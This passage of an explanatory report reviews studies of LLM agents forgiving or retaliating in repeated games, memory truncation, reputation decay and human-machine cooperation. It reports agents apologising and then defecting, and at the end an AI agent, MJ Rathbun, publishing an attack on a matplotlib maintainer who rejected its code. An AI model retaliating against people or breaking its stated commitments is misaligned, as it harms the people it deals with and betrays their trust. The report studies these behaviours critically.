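Mistral often defected after apologising. After mutual defection, it cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% of the time if it had not. In all 30 trials in which one Mistral agent had exploited the other and neither had information about earlier rounds, both the victim and the offender apologised and then defected.

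The reasons agents gave were no better a guide to whether both would cooperate afterwards. When Claude apologised for exploiting its partner and said it wanted to repair trust, both agents then cooperated about 74% of the time, compared with about 23% when Mistral gave the same reason.

Some of the mismatches look like confusion. In several messages, Claude proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing Option A, which was the option to defect. One of these messages followed a round in which both had cooperated. If an agent has misread the table of penalties, its defection may not be retaliation, and researchers can't distinguish the two from the moves alone.

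### Apologies with compensation

In the other experiment, an apologising agent could take over some of its partner's penalty points. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude took points only after exploiting their partner, while Mistral also did so after mutual defection. The table covers the 30 trials per model in which the agent had exploited its partner. The last three columns include only the trials in which it took points.

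| | Trials with a payment | Average payment | Offender cooperated | Victim cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Gemini's results most strongly suggest that payment helps. In the 22 trials in which Gemini apologised and cooperated but paid nothing, the victim defected 18 times. The victim cooperated in all eight trials in which Gemini paid. The average payment was 5 points, half of the victim's 10-point penalty. The payment may well have persuaded the victim, but Gemini chose when to pay, and it did so in only eight trials.

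For Claude, the pattern was reversed. Both agents cooperated in 3 of the 14 trials with a payment, compared with 9 of the 16 in which Claude apologised without paying. With so few trials, that difference could be chance. But Mistral always paid and its victims almost always retaliated, so paying doesn't guarantee forgiveness.

The evolutionary models would predict that the offender has to transfer more points than it gained by defecting. That gain is 2 points in two versions of the game and 5 in the harsh version, so the average transfers of 3.5 to 5 points are high enough in the first two but not in the third. But the experiment is not a good test of the theory. The agents had made no agreement beforehand, each chose how much to transfer, and there was only one move left to play. The transfer also appeared only as a number in the prompt and did not affect any later score.

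### What these games can predict

A designer might object that these results reveal little about deployed agents. A purchasing agent doesn't work from a table of four payoffs, and it can ask why the yeast is late, check the carrier's records or order from someone else. Language models were also trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may be repeating that text instead of showing how they would act in a real dispute.

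The evidence supports much of this objection. GPT-4 never forgave a single defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the pricing experiments described earlier, agents running on GPT-4 answered a 10-cent price cut with a cut of about 1 cent. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because a seller can choose how much to retaliate, while a player in the prisoner's dilemma can only cooperate or defect. Still, nobody would have predicted the second result from the first alone. Even within the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o mini's forgiveness rate rose from 15.5% to 47.3% when the researchers changed its opponents. A model's forgiveness rate in one game is therefore a poor estimate of how often it will forgive elsewhere.

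Differences between models may carry over better. OpenAI's model was more forgiving than Google's in all five tournaments in the first table of forgiveness rates, and again in the apology experiments a year later, which used newer models and different instructions. When compensation was possible, GPT-5.5 agents cooperated 97% of the time right after being exploited, and Gemini agents 35%. Claude's ranking was less consistent. It was the most forgiving model in the 2025 tournament, but with compensation possible it cooperated 53% of the time after being exploited, well below GPT-5.5.

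Willis and colleagues found that models recognised the structure of the game and used strategies from game theory even when the prompts described real-world situations. This makes the laboratory results more relevant to situations that resemble the game than to those that don't. But recognising the game is not enough to make a model play it the same way every time, since the wording of the prompts still made a large difference to how well Claude's strategies coped with errors.

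The apology experiment also used only pairs of identical models. Two copies of GPT-5.5 may understand each other's apologies in a way a mixed pair would not, and a Mistral agent may exploit a GPT-5.5 agent that apologises to it and then cooperates. Businesses often can't choose which model the other side uses.

These games are therefore most useful for comparing versions of an agent and finding faults, such as a strategy that can't recover from one error or an apology that the agent doesn't honor. After fixing a fault, a designer should test the agent again on its actual task, with a few late deliveries and misread invoices added. The objection is weakest for strategies written in advance, because the designer can test the same code that the agent will run.

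## Shortening or erasing an agent's memory of wrongdoing

A language-model agent usually has no record of past rounds except what its software includes in the prompt, the text the model receives before each decision. Its designer can cut that record to the last few rounds, delete particular entries or give old events less weight. These changes are easier than retraining the model, so they are tempting remedies for an agent that retaliates too much.

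### Longer histories, less cooperation

*The Memory Curse* tests shortening an agent's memory on seven open models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B. Two or three copies of a model played a game for up to 500 rounds and were told that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another. For each move, an agent saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, wrote brief reasoning and then chose.

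The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, both players earn 10 points if they trust each other and 4 if neither does. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both players get that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower claim gets that claim plus 2 points, and the other player gets the lower claim minus 2. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation.

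Cooperation fell as the history got longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves at each history length for five of the 28.

| | 0 rounds | 2 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 3.8 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
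| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, prisoner's dilemma | 2.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-OSS-20B lost most of its cooperation when its history was lengthened from three rounds to five, so cutting its history from 80 rounds to 10 would have restored almost no cooperation. GPT-OSS-120B still cooperated almost all the time in the trust game with five rounds of history. Designers therefore have to test each model to find a safe history length.

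Some of the 18 declines are small, such as Mistral's in the trust game. In others, cooperation fell far more than earnings did. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation in the traveler's dilemma fell from 88.9% with two rounds of history to 8.0% with 80 rounds, but its average earnings fell only from 4.85 points to 3.97. The agents had apparently settled on claiming 4 each instead of 5.

### How an old defection stays in view

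These games had no accidental moves, so the models chose every defection. A longer history keeps each defection in the prompt for longer. If the brewery's yeast goes missing in week 3, then by week 6 a bakery agent that sees two weeks of history no longer sees the incident, while an agent that sees 80 weeks still sees it in week 83, along with any retaliation that followed.

In the trust game, one Gemma agent with two rounds of history answered a defection by cooperating, reasoning that this might disrupt the pattern. With 80 rounds of history, it noted in round 256 that its partner always defected, and it kept defecting too. The partner was another copy of Gemma, which probably had the same reason not to cooperate first.

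The researchers also counted words in the agents' reasoning. Words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer as histories grew longer, by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B, while words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common. This suggests that the agents gave up on cooperation rather than becoming more vindictive. But agents already stuck in mutual defection have less cooperation to write about, so the change in wording may be a result of the breakdown in cooperation rather than its cause.

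### Four tests of the cause

A long prompt might confuse a model regardless of its content. To rule this out in the trust game, the researchers kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced all except the latest few with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves.

| | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds only | 2 real and 78 invented |
|---|---|---|---|
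| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 51.2 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 28.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 50.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2 | 45.0 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 |

Every model cooperated more with the invented rounds, even though the prompt was just as long, so the content of the history matters as well as its length. The middle column, from the main experiment, is more useful to a designer. For Gemma, shortening the history raised cooperation from about 10% to 51%, and only a false record of good behaviour raised it to 84%. Giving an agent a false record is deception rather than forgetting, and it could lead the agent to trust a habitual cheat.

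The second test paired an agent that saw two rounds of history with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the short-memory agent cooperated more than its partner with all five models tested. With Llama-4-Scout, the short-memory agent cooperated 32% of the time and the long-memory agent 4%. Part of the gap may come from the agents' roles, because the two roles in this game have different payoffs and the short-memory agent was player 1 in the reported pairings.

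In the public goods game, the researchers put one short-memory agent with two long-memory ones. With GPT-OSS-20B, the short-memory agent contributed 38% of the time and the others 5%. Under the game's rules, the short-memory agent therefore earned about 0.86 points a round and each partner about 1.19. It would have earned more by never contributing. Shortening one agent's memory can therefore cost its owner money if the other agents keep theirs. The pattern didn't hold for every model. Mixed groups of Llama-4-Scout agents cooperated about 90% of the time, more than groups with only short or only long memories.

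The third test removed the written reasoning, so the agents answered with only a move. With 80 rounds of history, this raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 settings, lowered it in four and made no difference in seven. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 100% in the trust game, while Gemma's fell from 53% to zero in the public goods game. Reasoning often makes the decline in cooperation worse, but the decline can happen without it. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation still fell from 97% to 25% as its history grew from two rounds to 80.

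For the last test, the researchers gave Mistral-7B extra training on 1,751 selected examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, the model's cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game. It also rose from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma, although the training included no examples from those two games.

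This evidence doesn't establish that Mistral learned to think ahead, because it may simply have learned to cooperate. About 98% of reasoning in this style ended in cooperation, although the researchers didn't select examples by the move that followed. A match against a partner that keeps defecting would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers report no such match. If the trained model cooperates whatever its partner does, it can't deter defection.

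### No history, and ten settings without a decline

A shorter history may help, but in all 28 settings agents cooperated less with no history than with two rounds, often far less. In the public goods game, Llama-3.3-70B contributed 2.9% of the time with no history and 100% with a single round.

*Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* explains that a player that remembers nothing can use only unconditional strategies, such as cooperating with a fixed probability. It can't reward a partner or retaliate against one, so its partner has no reason to cooperate. The models seem to have reasoned this way. With no history, Gemma cooperated on 2.7% of its moves in the prisoner's dilemma when it reasoned first and on 99.9% when it didn't.

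The researchers classify the ten settings without a decline as "memory immune", meaning that cooperation stayed at 95% or more at every history length. However, not all the zero-history results meet this threshold, and Qwen dipped to 90.2% in the trust game at a nonzero history length.

"Immune" is probably too strong a word. In seven of the ten settings, the agents cooperated at least 99.8% of the time with any length of history, so their histories contained almost no defections. The researchers argue that stronger models notice defections and choose to look past them, because these models mention defection in up to 90% of their reasoning. But if both players always cooperated, the defections they mention must be hypothetical. In the trust game, where Llama-3.3-70B did encounter defections, its cooperation fell from 51% with two rounds of history to 7% with 80. To test for immunity, researchers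 would have to add some defections to a history that has none.

### Deleting the defections

*Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) tested the second remedy, deleting particular entries. Four small OpenAI and Google models played 20 rounds, with the same payoffs as the examples here, against a program that always defected. After 14 rounds, the researchers deleted the opponent's defections from some agents' histories and cut others to the last three or seven rounds. A control group kept its history unchanged.

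| | Cooperation before | Cooperation after | Change in points | Change for agents shown a history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (control) | 25.2% | 19.8% | −5.36 | −10.02 |
| Defections deleted | 26.9% | 21.9% | −5.06 | −4.17 |
| Last 3 rounds only | 24.9% | 20.5% | −4.37 | −7.04 |
| Last 7 rounds only | 25.5% | 18.4% | −7.04 | −9.23 |

Monoli and colleagues conclude that erasing the evidence "deepens the collapse of cooperation". The control group's results contradict this, because cooperation there fell by about as much without any deletion. The difference between the first two rows is 0.3 points, or about one of the 288 moves each group made after the change.

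Half of the agents had never seen a history, so there was nothing to delete, and the last column leaves them out. Among the rest, cooperation fell less after a deletion than in the control group, which might mean that deletion helped a little. But that comparison uses only 144 later moves per group, and moves from the same game aren't independent.

Much of the decline also comes from how the researchers measured it. Nearly all the agents that saw a history cooperated in the first round, before their opponent had done anything, and cooperation collapsed in the second. The first round alone adds about 7 points to the average for the first 14 rounds, which makes cooperation in the later rounds look low by comparison.

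A more basic problem is that the opponent is a program that always defects. Cooperating with it earns 0 and defecting earns 1, so an agent that started cooperating again after the deletion would have made a mistake. The experiment can't show whether forgetting repairs a relationship, because this opponent would never have cooperated. A better test would use a partner that defects once and then reciprocates.

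Half of the agents wrote reflections on the game, which stayed in the prompt after the deletion, so an agent that could no longer see the defections might still read its own note that the opponent couldn't be trusted. After the deletion, cooperation fell by 9.3 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 0.8 among those that didn't. In the control group, the figures were 7.8 and 2.9, so the notes may have mattered more when they were the only evidence left. The samples are too small to confirm this, and nobody tried deleting the notes, but a designer who wants an agent to forget an incident should check its summaries as well as its logs.

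### Limited memory in people

*The Memory Curse* compares its results with an experiment on people by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*. They had 368 university students play 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight, with a random anonymous partner each round. Players couldn't recognise their partners, so Ma and colleagues could control what they remembered about each other by having the computer show between zero and four of the pair's most recent rounds together, depending on the session.

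Cooperation fell to about 10% with no history. It was highest, at about 60%, with two rounds of history, significantly more than with none or four. Cooperation ended up above 50% with any history, so remembering four rounds instead of two reduced it only modestly.

Ma and colleagues found that a longer history had two opposite effects. It made mutual cooperation steadier, because players were less likely to betray a partner who had cooperated in every round on display. But after a history of nothing but defection, players who saw two or more rounds were less likely to try cooperating again than players who saw one. To describe these effects, Ma and colleagues modelled the chance that a typical player cooperates as

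(n/L)^(0.097 × L) × (1 − 0.30^L),

where L is the number of rounds on display and n is how often the partner cooperated in them. If the partner always cooperated, the chance is 91% with two rounds and 99% with four. If the partner cooperated half the time, it is 80% with two rounds and 76% with four. The formula illustrates the trade-off but isn't independent evidence for it, because Ma and colleagues chose its two constants to match the cooperation rates that they had observed.

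The human results support the finding that some memory is much better than none, but they provide very little evidence about long memories, since nobody saw more than four rounds. Other models of cooperation suggest the opposite. For example, longer memory promoted cooperation in the simulations in *Prisoner’s dilemma game model Based on historical strategy information*.

### Records that fade

An agent can also keep its whole history but give older events less weight. Reputation systems, which combine many people's reports about a trader into one score, have long done this. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, add up the good reports about a trader, r, and the bad ones, s, and calculate

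score = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

A trader with no reports scores 0.5, and one with seven good reports and one bad scores 0.8. This treats all reports alike, however old. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that such a model assumes that a trader's chance of behaving well never changes. To allow for change, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old totals by a forgetting factor λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, each time a new report arrives:

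new r = λ × old r + latest good report,

and likewise for s. With λ = 1 the system forgets nothing, and with λ = 0 it counts only the latest report. With λ = 0.9, the factor that the negotiating agents in the opening section used, a bad report keeps about 35% of its weight after ten more reports.

Suppose the brewery sells to many buyers, who file one report per delivery. After a long run of honest deliveries, r settles at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Then the brewery takes one buyer's money and sends nothing.

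| | r | s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long honest record | 10 | 0 | 0.917 |
| After the missed delivery | 9 | 1 | 0.833 |
| 8 honest deliveries later | 9.57 | 0.43 | 0.881 |
| 20 honest deliveries later | 9.88 | 0.12 | 0.907 |

If buyers pay in advance for large orders only when the score is at least 0.88, the brewery can cheat on a large order, fill eight small ones honestly and qualify again. If it does this repeatedly, earlier frauds still lower its score, so it needs eleven small orders between frauds, but the scheme may still be very profitable.

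Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to reports on valuable transactions. If the large order counts ten times as much as a small one, the fraud lowers the score to 0.476, and the brewery needs 29 small deliveries to recover.

In this system the brewery has to keep trading honestly to recover, because the totals change only when a report arrives. A system that faded reports by the day would let an offender recover by waiting. A trader with ten recent bad reports and no good ones scores 0.083. With daily fading at λ = 0.9, that would rise to 0.47 after 40 idle days, almost the same as a newcomer's score.

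A system that never forgets also has a weakness, because traders can rely on an old reputation for a long time. With λ = 1 and 100 good reports, the brewery scores 0.990. It could then cheat twelve buyers in a row and still score 0.886, enough to qualify for large orders. Jøsang and Ismail describe a real case in which three men nearly sold a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from honest sales. Fading shortens the time that traders can rely on old good reports, so a lower λ is harsher on a recent offence and milder on an old one.

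The right λ therefore depends on how traders behave and how much they can take in a single fraud. BitTorrent can forget after 20 seconds because a cheat gets little more than a brief turn in an upload slot. Hazard and Singh (2009) propose comparing reputation systems by measuring how each one responds to an agent that tries to maximise its own gain. A designer could use the same test to help choose λ.

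### What the agent reads and what its operator keeps

A company that runs an agent has two kinds of record to consider, and changing one need not change the other. Decision memory holds the past events that the agent or its software uses to choose a move. The audit record lets people or other programs find out later what happened.

The experiments give some reason to shorten decision memory. In *The Memory Curse*, a shorter history increased cooperation in most settings, as long as the agents saw at least a round or two. The evidence comes from a few open models playing mostly against copies of themselves, so a designer should test a shorter memory on the actual agent before relying on it.

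None of this evidence supports deleting the audit record. The researchers shortened only what the agents saw and kept their own logs of every game. A full record was also useful in the study of negotiating agents, where the researchers had to go back to the original evidence to test other forgetting factors.

Jøsang and Ismail's formula needs only the two running totals, so an operator could save storage by deleting each report after counting it. But a bad-report total of 0.35 could come from one complete failure ten reports ago or a minor complaint yesterday. The operator couldn't tell which, and couldn't remove a report that later turned out to be false. If the bakery's software logs a delivery as missing when it arrived, someone has to be able to find that entry and correct it.

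A full audit record also makes a short decision memory safer. Suppose the bakery's agent sees two weeks of history and overlooks a single missed delivery. The brewery can then withhold its yeast every third week, because the previous offence is no longer in that history. The brewery averages about 3.67 a week and the bakery 2, instead of 3 each. The agent never sees more than one offence at a time, but the audit record contains 17 or 18 from a year. A simple program could count them and alert a person, or stop the trade, once there are more than accidents would explain.

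For this to work, the agent mustn't be able to search the audit record during routine decisions, or the old incidents will end up back in its prompt. It could instead receive a short summary, such as the number of missed deliveries in the past year. *The Memory Curse* suggests summaries for further research but doesn't test them, so nobody yet knows whether a model would react less strongly to a count of offences than to a list of them.

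## Experiments in which people play against forgiving and retaliating machines

Most of the agents described so far dealt with other programs. A person who knows their partner is a machine may respond differently to the same rule, for instance because they feel less obliged to treat it fairly. Researchers have tested this with the same kinds of games, and recently with language models as partners.

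### Kindness that people didn't return

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with almost 2,000 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each person played one game once, for money, against another person or an AI agent. In the first experiments, the researchers told players that the agent was being developed to reason like a human. The agent cooperated about as often as people had in the same position.

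The clearest results come from a trust game. The first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. The table also covers a prisoner's dilemma and two related games, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In the Stag Hunt, a player whose partner cooperates earns the most by cooperating too.

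| | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI agent to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People took advantage of the machine when doing so earned them more money. They expected it to cooperate about as much as a person would, so distrust doesn't explain why they cooperated less with it. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain it either. In the Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperator would have put them ahead of the machine but cost them money, and they cooperated with it almost as often as with people.

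The trust game provides much stronger evidence than the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. In those two games, the differences are statistically significant only because Karpus and colleagues tested for a change in just one direction. With a two-sided test, both p-values would be slightly above the usual 5% threshold.

In another game, the AI agent took a risk from which it could gain nothing, and the person then chose between sharing the money equally and taking all of it. Only 22% shared with the agent, while 43% shared with a person. Those who took everything felt significantly less guilty if their partner was a machine.

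The first player earns about 53 points on average by trusting a second player who reciprocates 75% of the time, and 30 by stopping. If the second player reciprocates only 34% of the time, trusting earns about 24. An agent that learned from these results to earn as much as possible would therefore stop trusting people, and Karpus and colleagues warn that machines may become less cooperative in this way.

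### Differences between countries, and who gets the money

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. In the trust game, 56% of second players in Japan cooperated with the AI agent and 66% with a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, the figures were 42% and 41%.

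The Japanese participants also felt guiltier about exploiting the machine, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans. Guilt may be why they exploited it less, but the experiment can't show this.

The researchers' conclusion that this kind of exploitation is absent in Japan is too strong, because their sample gave them only a 23% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one they observed. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, at least in the trust game.

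Nobody received the machine's points in these games, so exploiting it cost no one any money. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* found that participants mostly stopped caring about their partner's payoff when nobody received it or when it went to the machine itself. Many treated a machine like a person only when a human received its payoff. Deployed agents usually act on someone's behalf, so these games may exaggerate how often people would exploit them. But in a follow-up by Karpus and colleagues, people still exploited the agent in the trust game when its earnings went to an institution.

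### A program that punishes and talks

The players in those games met only once, so the machine had no chance to retaliate. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) studied longer relationships, comparing 25 algorithms in 144 types of two-player game. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the whole set. The best algorithm overall, S++, switches between strategies. The researchers then enabled S++ to send and respond to messages, and called the result S# (pronounced "S sharp").

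S# works as follows:

1. Before the game, it computes a set of complete strategies. Five are "trigger" strategies, which follow a joint plan and punish a partner that departs from it. Five others follow such plans without punishing.
2. It rules out any strategy whose best expected payoff is below its aspiration level, the average payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable.
3. Among the remaining strategies, it considers only those that fit the plan its partner last proposed, if there are any.
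4. It follows one strategy for *m* rounds, updates its aspiration level and chooses again.

The update is

new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff over the last *m* rounds,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose that λᵐ is 0.9 and S# starts with an aspiration of 4 in the bakery's game. Mutual cooperation pays only 3, so S# considers only strategies that might exploit its partner. If the partner resists and both earn 1, the aspiration falls to 3.7, then 3.43, 3.19 and 2.97. At that point, strategies that offer mutual cooperation qualify. Crandall and colleagues saw this pattern when two copies of S++ played Chicken. Each tried to bully the other at first and then turned to fairer strategies.

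However, S++ can learn to keep bullying a partner that gives in. This helps it succeed in the game but makes it a questionable model for an agent that deals with the public.

S# can punish a partner through a trigger strategy, and can send threats, explanations and proposals. Its punishment need not be permanent, unlike grim trigger's, because it reconsiders its strategy every *m* rounds and favours strategies that fit a partner's proposal to cooperate.

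*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of the same study, illustrates the harm retaliation can do with a block-sharing game. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three, and a set that breaks the rules loses points. Players who alternate between the better and the worse set average 25 points each. If one player takes a block the other needs, the other can retaliate by spoiling the first player's set, and both lose points.

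### What talking added

In the last of three studies with people, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and a third game against each other and against S#. In some games, both players could send messages from a fixed list at the start of each round. The messages were cheap talk, meaning that they had no direct effect on payoffs and did not commit players to any action. Messaging doubled the proportion of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether the partner was a person or S#.

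In an earlier study of four games without messages, a person and the S++ algorithm reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds, and pairs of people did no better. The algorithm's ability to punish was not enough to make cooperation common, probably in part because a person who suddenly loses points can't tell whether the program is punishing them, trying to exploit them or choosing at random.

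S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and less praise. Participants still rated its intelligence, clarity and usefulness about the same as a human partner's. The study compared talking with not talking, but it didn't compare S# with a version that talked and never punished, so it can't show how much the threats contributed.

Pairs of S# programs cooperated more than pairs of people. Many people defected after establishing cooperation, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and a sizable number broke their promises, while S# usually did neither.

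### Telling people that their partner is a machine

Crandall and colleagues hid who each player's partner was, and many participants couldn't tell S# from a person. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and others tested what happens when people know they are playing with a machine. According to Karpus and colleagues, cooperation collapsed as soon as people knew.

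Designers therefore face a dilemma, because hiding that an agent is a machine may increase cooperation but deceives the people who deal with it. Karpus and colleagues add that people who are unsure whether their partner is human might start treating other people worse too.

Disclosure doesn't always have this effect. *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* reports a separate experiment in which the bots were labelled, with 128 people in 32 networks. The groups' wealth and satisfaction didn't differ significantly from those in networks with unlabelled bots. With bots that reciprocated, average wealth was 248 with labels and 228 without. Each group included several people, though, so a player who treated a bot badly could also affect human players.

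### Language models with three personalities

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in China play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Some students played with other people and the rest with agents running on GPT-4. Before each round, the two players exchanged messages in their own words. The researchers gave each agent one of three personas but never told it whether to cooperate or keep its promises.

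The table shows the results for students who knew whether their partners were machines.

| Agent's persona | How the agent played | Students' cooperation, compared with human partners |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative: help the partner | Almost always cooperated and kept its promises | Lower, by about half a standard deviation |
| Fair: balance both sides' interests, with slightly more weight on its own | Usually cooperated but sometimes broke a promise | No significant difference |
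| Selfish: maximise its own payoff | Usually defected and often broke promises | Lower, by about one standard deviation |

The results with the fair agents show that people don't necessarily cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine. Results were similar among students who were told only that their partners might be machines or humans.

The cooperative agents did worse than the fair ones, which seems to support firmness, though fear of retaliation can't explain the difference. Students knew that they would have a new partner in every round, so no agent could punish them later for exploiting it. The students' beliefs about each other may partly explain the difference. Those who played with fair agents expected the most cooperation from other students, while those who played with cooperative agents were split on whether others would exploit the agents or reciprocate.

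Wang and colleagues also fitted a curve relating students' cooperation to how often agents broke promises. From the coefficients they report, the curve peaks when an agent breaks about 18% of its promises. It would be a mistake to build an agent that breaks promises at that rate for this reason, because the agents with different personas also wrote different messages, and Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlations. An agent could instead promise less, for example by saying that it will cooperate only if it expects its partner to do the same.

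### A direct comparison of tit-for-tat and constant cooperation

To find out whether a machine's forgiveness leads people to exploit it, researchers need to vary how the machine responds to defection while the same pair keeps playing. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* comes closest to this design. Participants played repeatedly with a fixed program, which the researchers presented as either a bot or a person. The program played tit-for-tat, always cooperated, always defected or chose at random.

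Participants' odds of cooperating were 2.53 times as high with a tit-for-tat partner as with a random one, and 2.34 times as high with a partner that always cooperated. Someone who cooperated half the time with the random partner would cooperate about 72% of the time with tit-for-tat, about 70% with the partner that always cooperated, and about 36% with one that always defected.

People cooperated more with the unconditional cooperator than with the random partner, and this gap widened with each round, almost exactly as fast as it did for tit-for-tat. If people had learned to exploit the unconditional cooperator, their cooperation should have fallen as the game went on. This is evidence against the claim that a machine has to retaliate to keep people cooperating. But the estimates combine partners presented as bots with those presented as people, so they could mask a difference that appears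 only when people know they are playing a machine. The estimates are also imprecise, and tit-for-tat could have a moderate advantage.

Language-model partners should allow better tests. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or another person, and talked freely with their partner. This comparison isolates the effect of the partner's identity. Researchers could use the same set-up to compare a chatbot that retaliates with one that forgives.

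### Whether an agent should be firm with people

The argument for firmness is that an agent that always cooperates does not deter exploitation, and people seem especially willing to exploit machines. Ophelia Deroy, senior researcher on the original exploitation study, says in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that if people realise a robot will be "cooperative no matter what, we will use it to our selfish interest". If so, an agent that sometimes withholds cooperation would protect itself and give people a reason to treat it fairly.

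The one-shot games support only the first half of this argument, that some people exploit a machine when it can't respond. They don't show that these people would stop if it could. With the payoffs in Karpus and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat would deter a self-interested player if the chance of meeting again were at least (100 − 70)/(70 − 0), or about 43%.

These results may not apply to AI assistants. In the laboratory, a firm machine withholds points from an equal who is also trying to earn them, whereas a deployed assistant works for its user. If it gives a rude user a worse answer in return, it fails at its job, and the user may not notice that the answer is worse. Retaliation that the user can't recognise doesn't deter anything. The 2025 study by Karpus and colleagues explicitly excludes people's use of their own tools and looks at machines that someone else is using.

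An assistant can deal with mistreatment without retaliating. It can refuse a particular request, end an abusive conversation or refer the matter to the company that runs it. It can also refuse to help a user harm someone else. If the user returns the next day with a reasonable request, the assistant can simply help.

This objection is much weaker when the agent represents one side in a deal. If a human supplier keeps taking the bakery's sugar without sending yeast, an agent that keeps shipping is failing its owner. It can stop shipping, but the experiments with S# suggest it should also explain why and say what would restart trade. It could demand payment in advance, which protects the bakery without punishing anyone. It might also help to remind the supplier that a real business bears the loss.

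AI agents also encounter bystanders, who are neither their users nor their trading partners. According to Wang and colleagues, drivers are more likely to deny the right of way at a junction to a self-driving car than to another human driver. A car that tried to discourage this by not braking could injure someone, and it may never meet the same driver again. Traffic law can penalise the driver without putting anyone at risk.

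The experiments also limited S# to withholding points and sending messages from a fixed list. An agent with internet access can do far more, and one attacked a person who had rejected its code for the matplotlib software library. Evidence that people tolerate S#'s threats in a game does not justify letting an agent decide for itself how to punish someone.

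## An agent that attacked a person who rejected its code

An AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun looked for bugs in scientific software and offered fixes. In February 2026, it offered a fix to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the fix, and the agent then published an article attacking him. Most of the available evidence comes from Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and three follow-up posts.

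MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give a language model a personality and leave it working on their own computer, with access to the internet. The person who sets up such an agent is its operator. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous at the time and still is.

### A routine refusal

According to NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected*, the agent submitted its pull request, a proposed change to the code, on 10 February. Benchmarks suggested the change would make one operation about 36% faster.

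Shambaugh closed the agent's pull request because matplotlib requires a human who can show they understand any new code. The maintainers adopted this policy because coding agents were producing more poor contributions than volunteers could review. The task was also a "good first issue", which the project sets aside for beginners. Shambaugh explains that he spent longer describing the task and measuring the benefit than it would have taken him to make the change himself. He did this so that a new programmer could learn from the task, and that effort is wasted on an agent that won't stay with the project.

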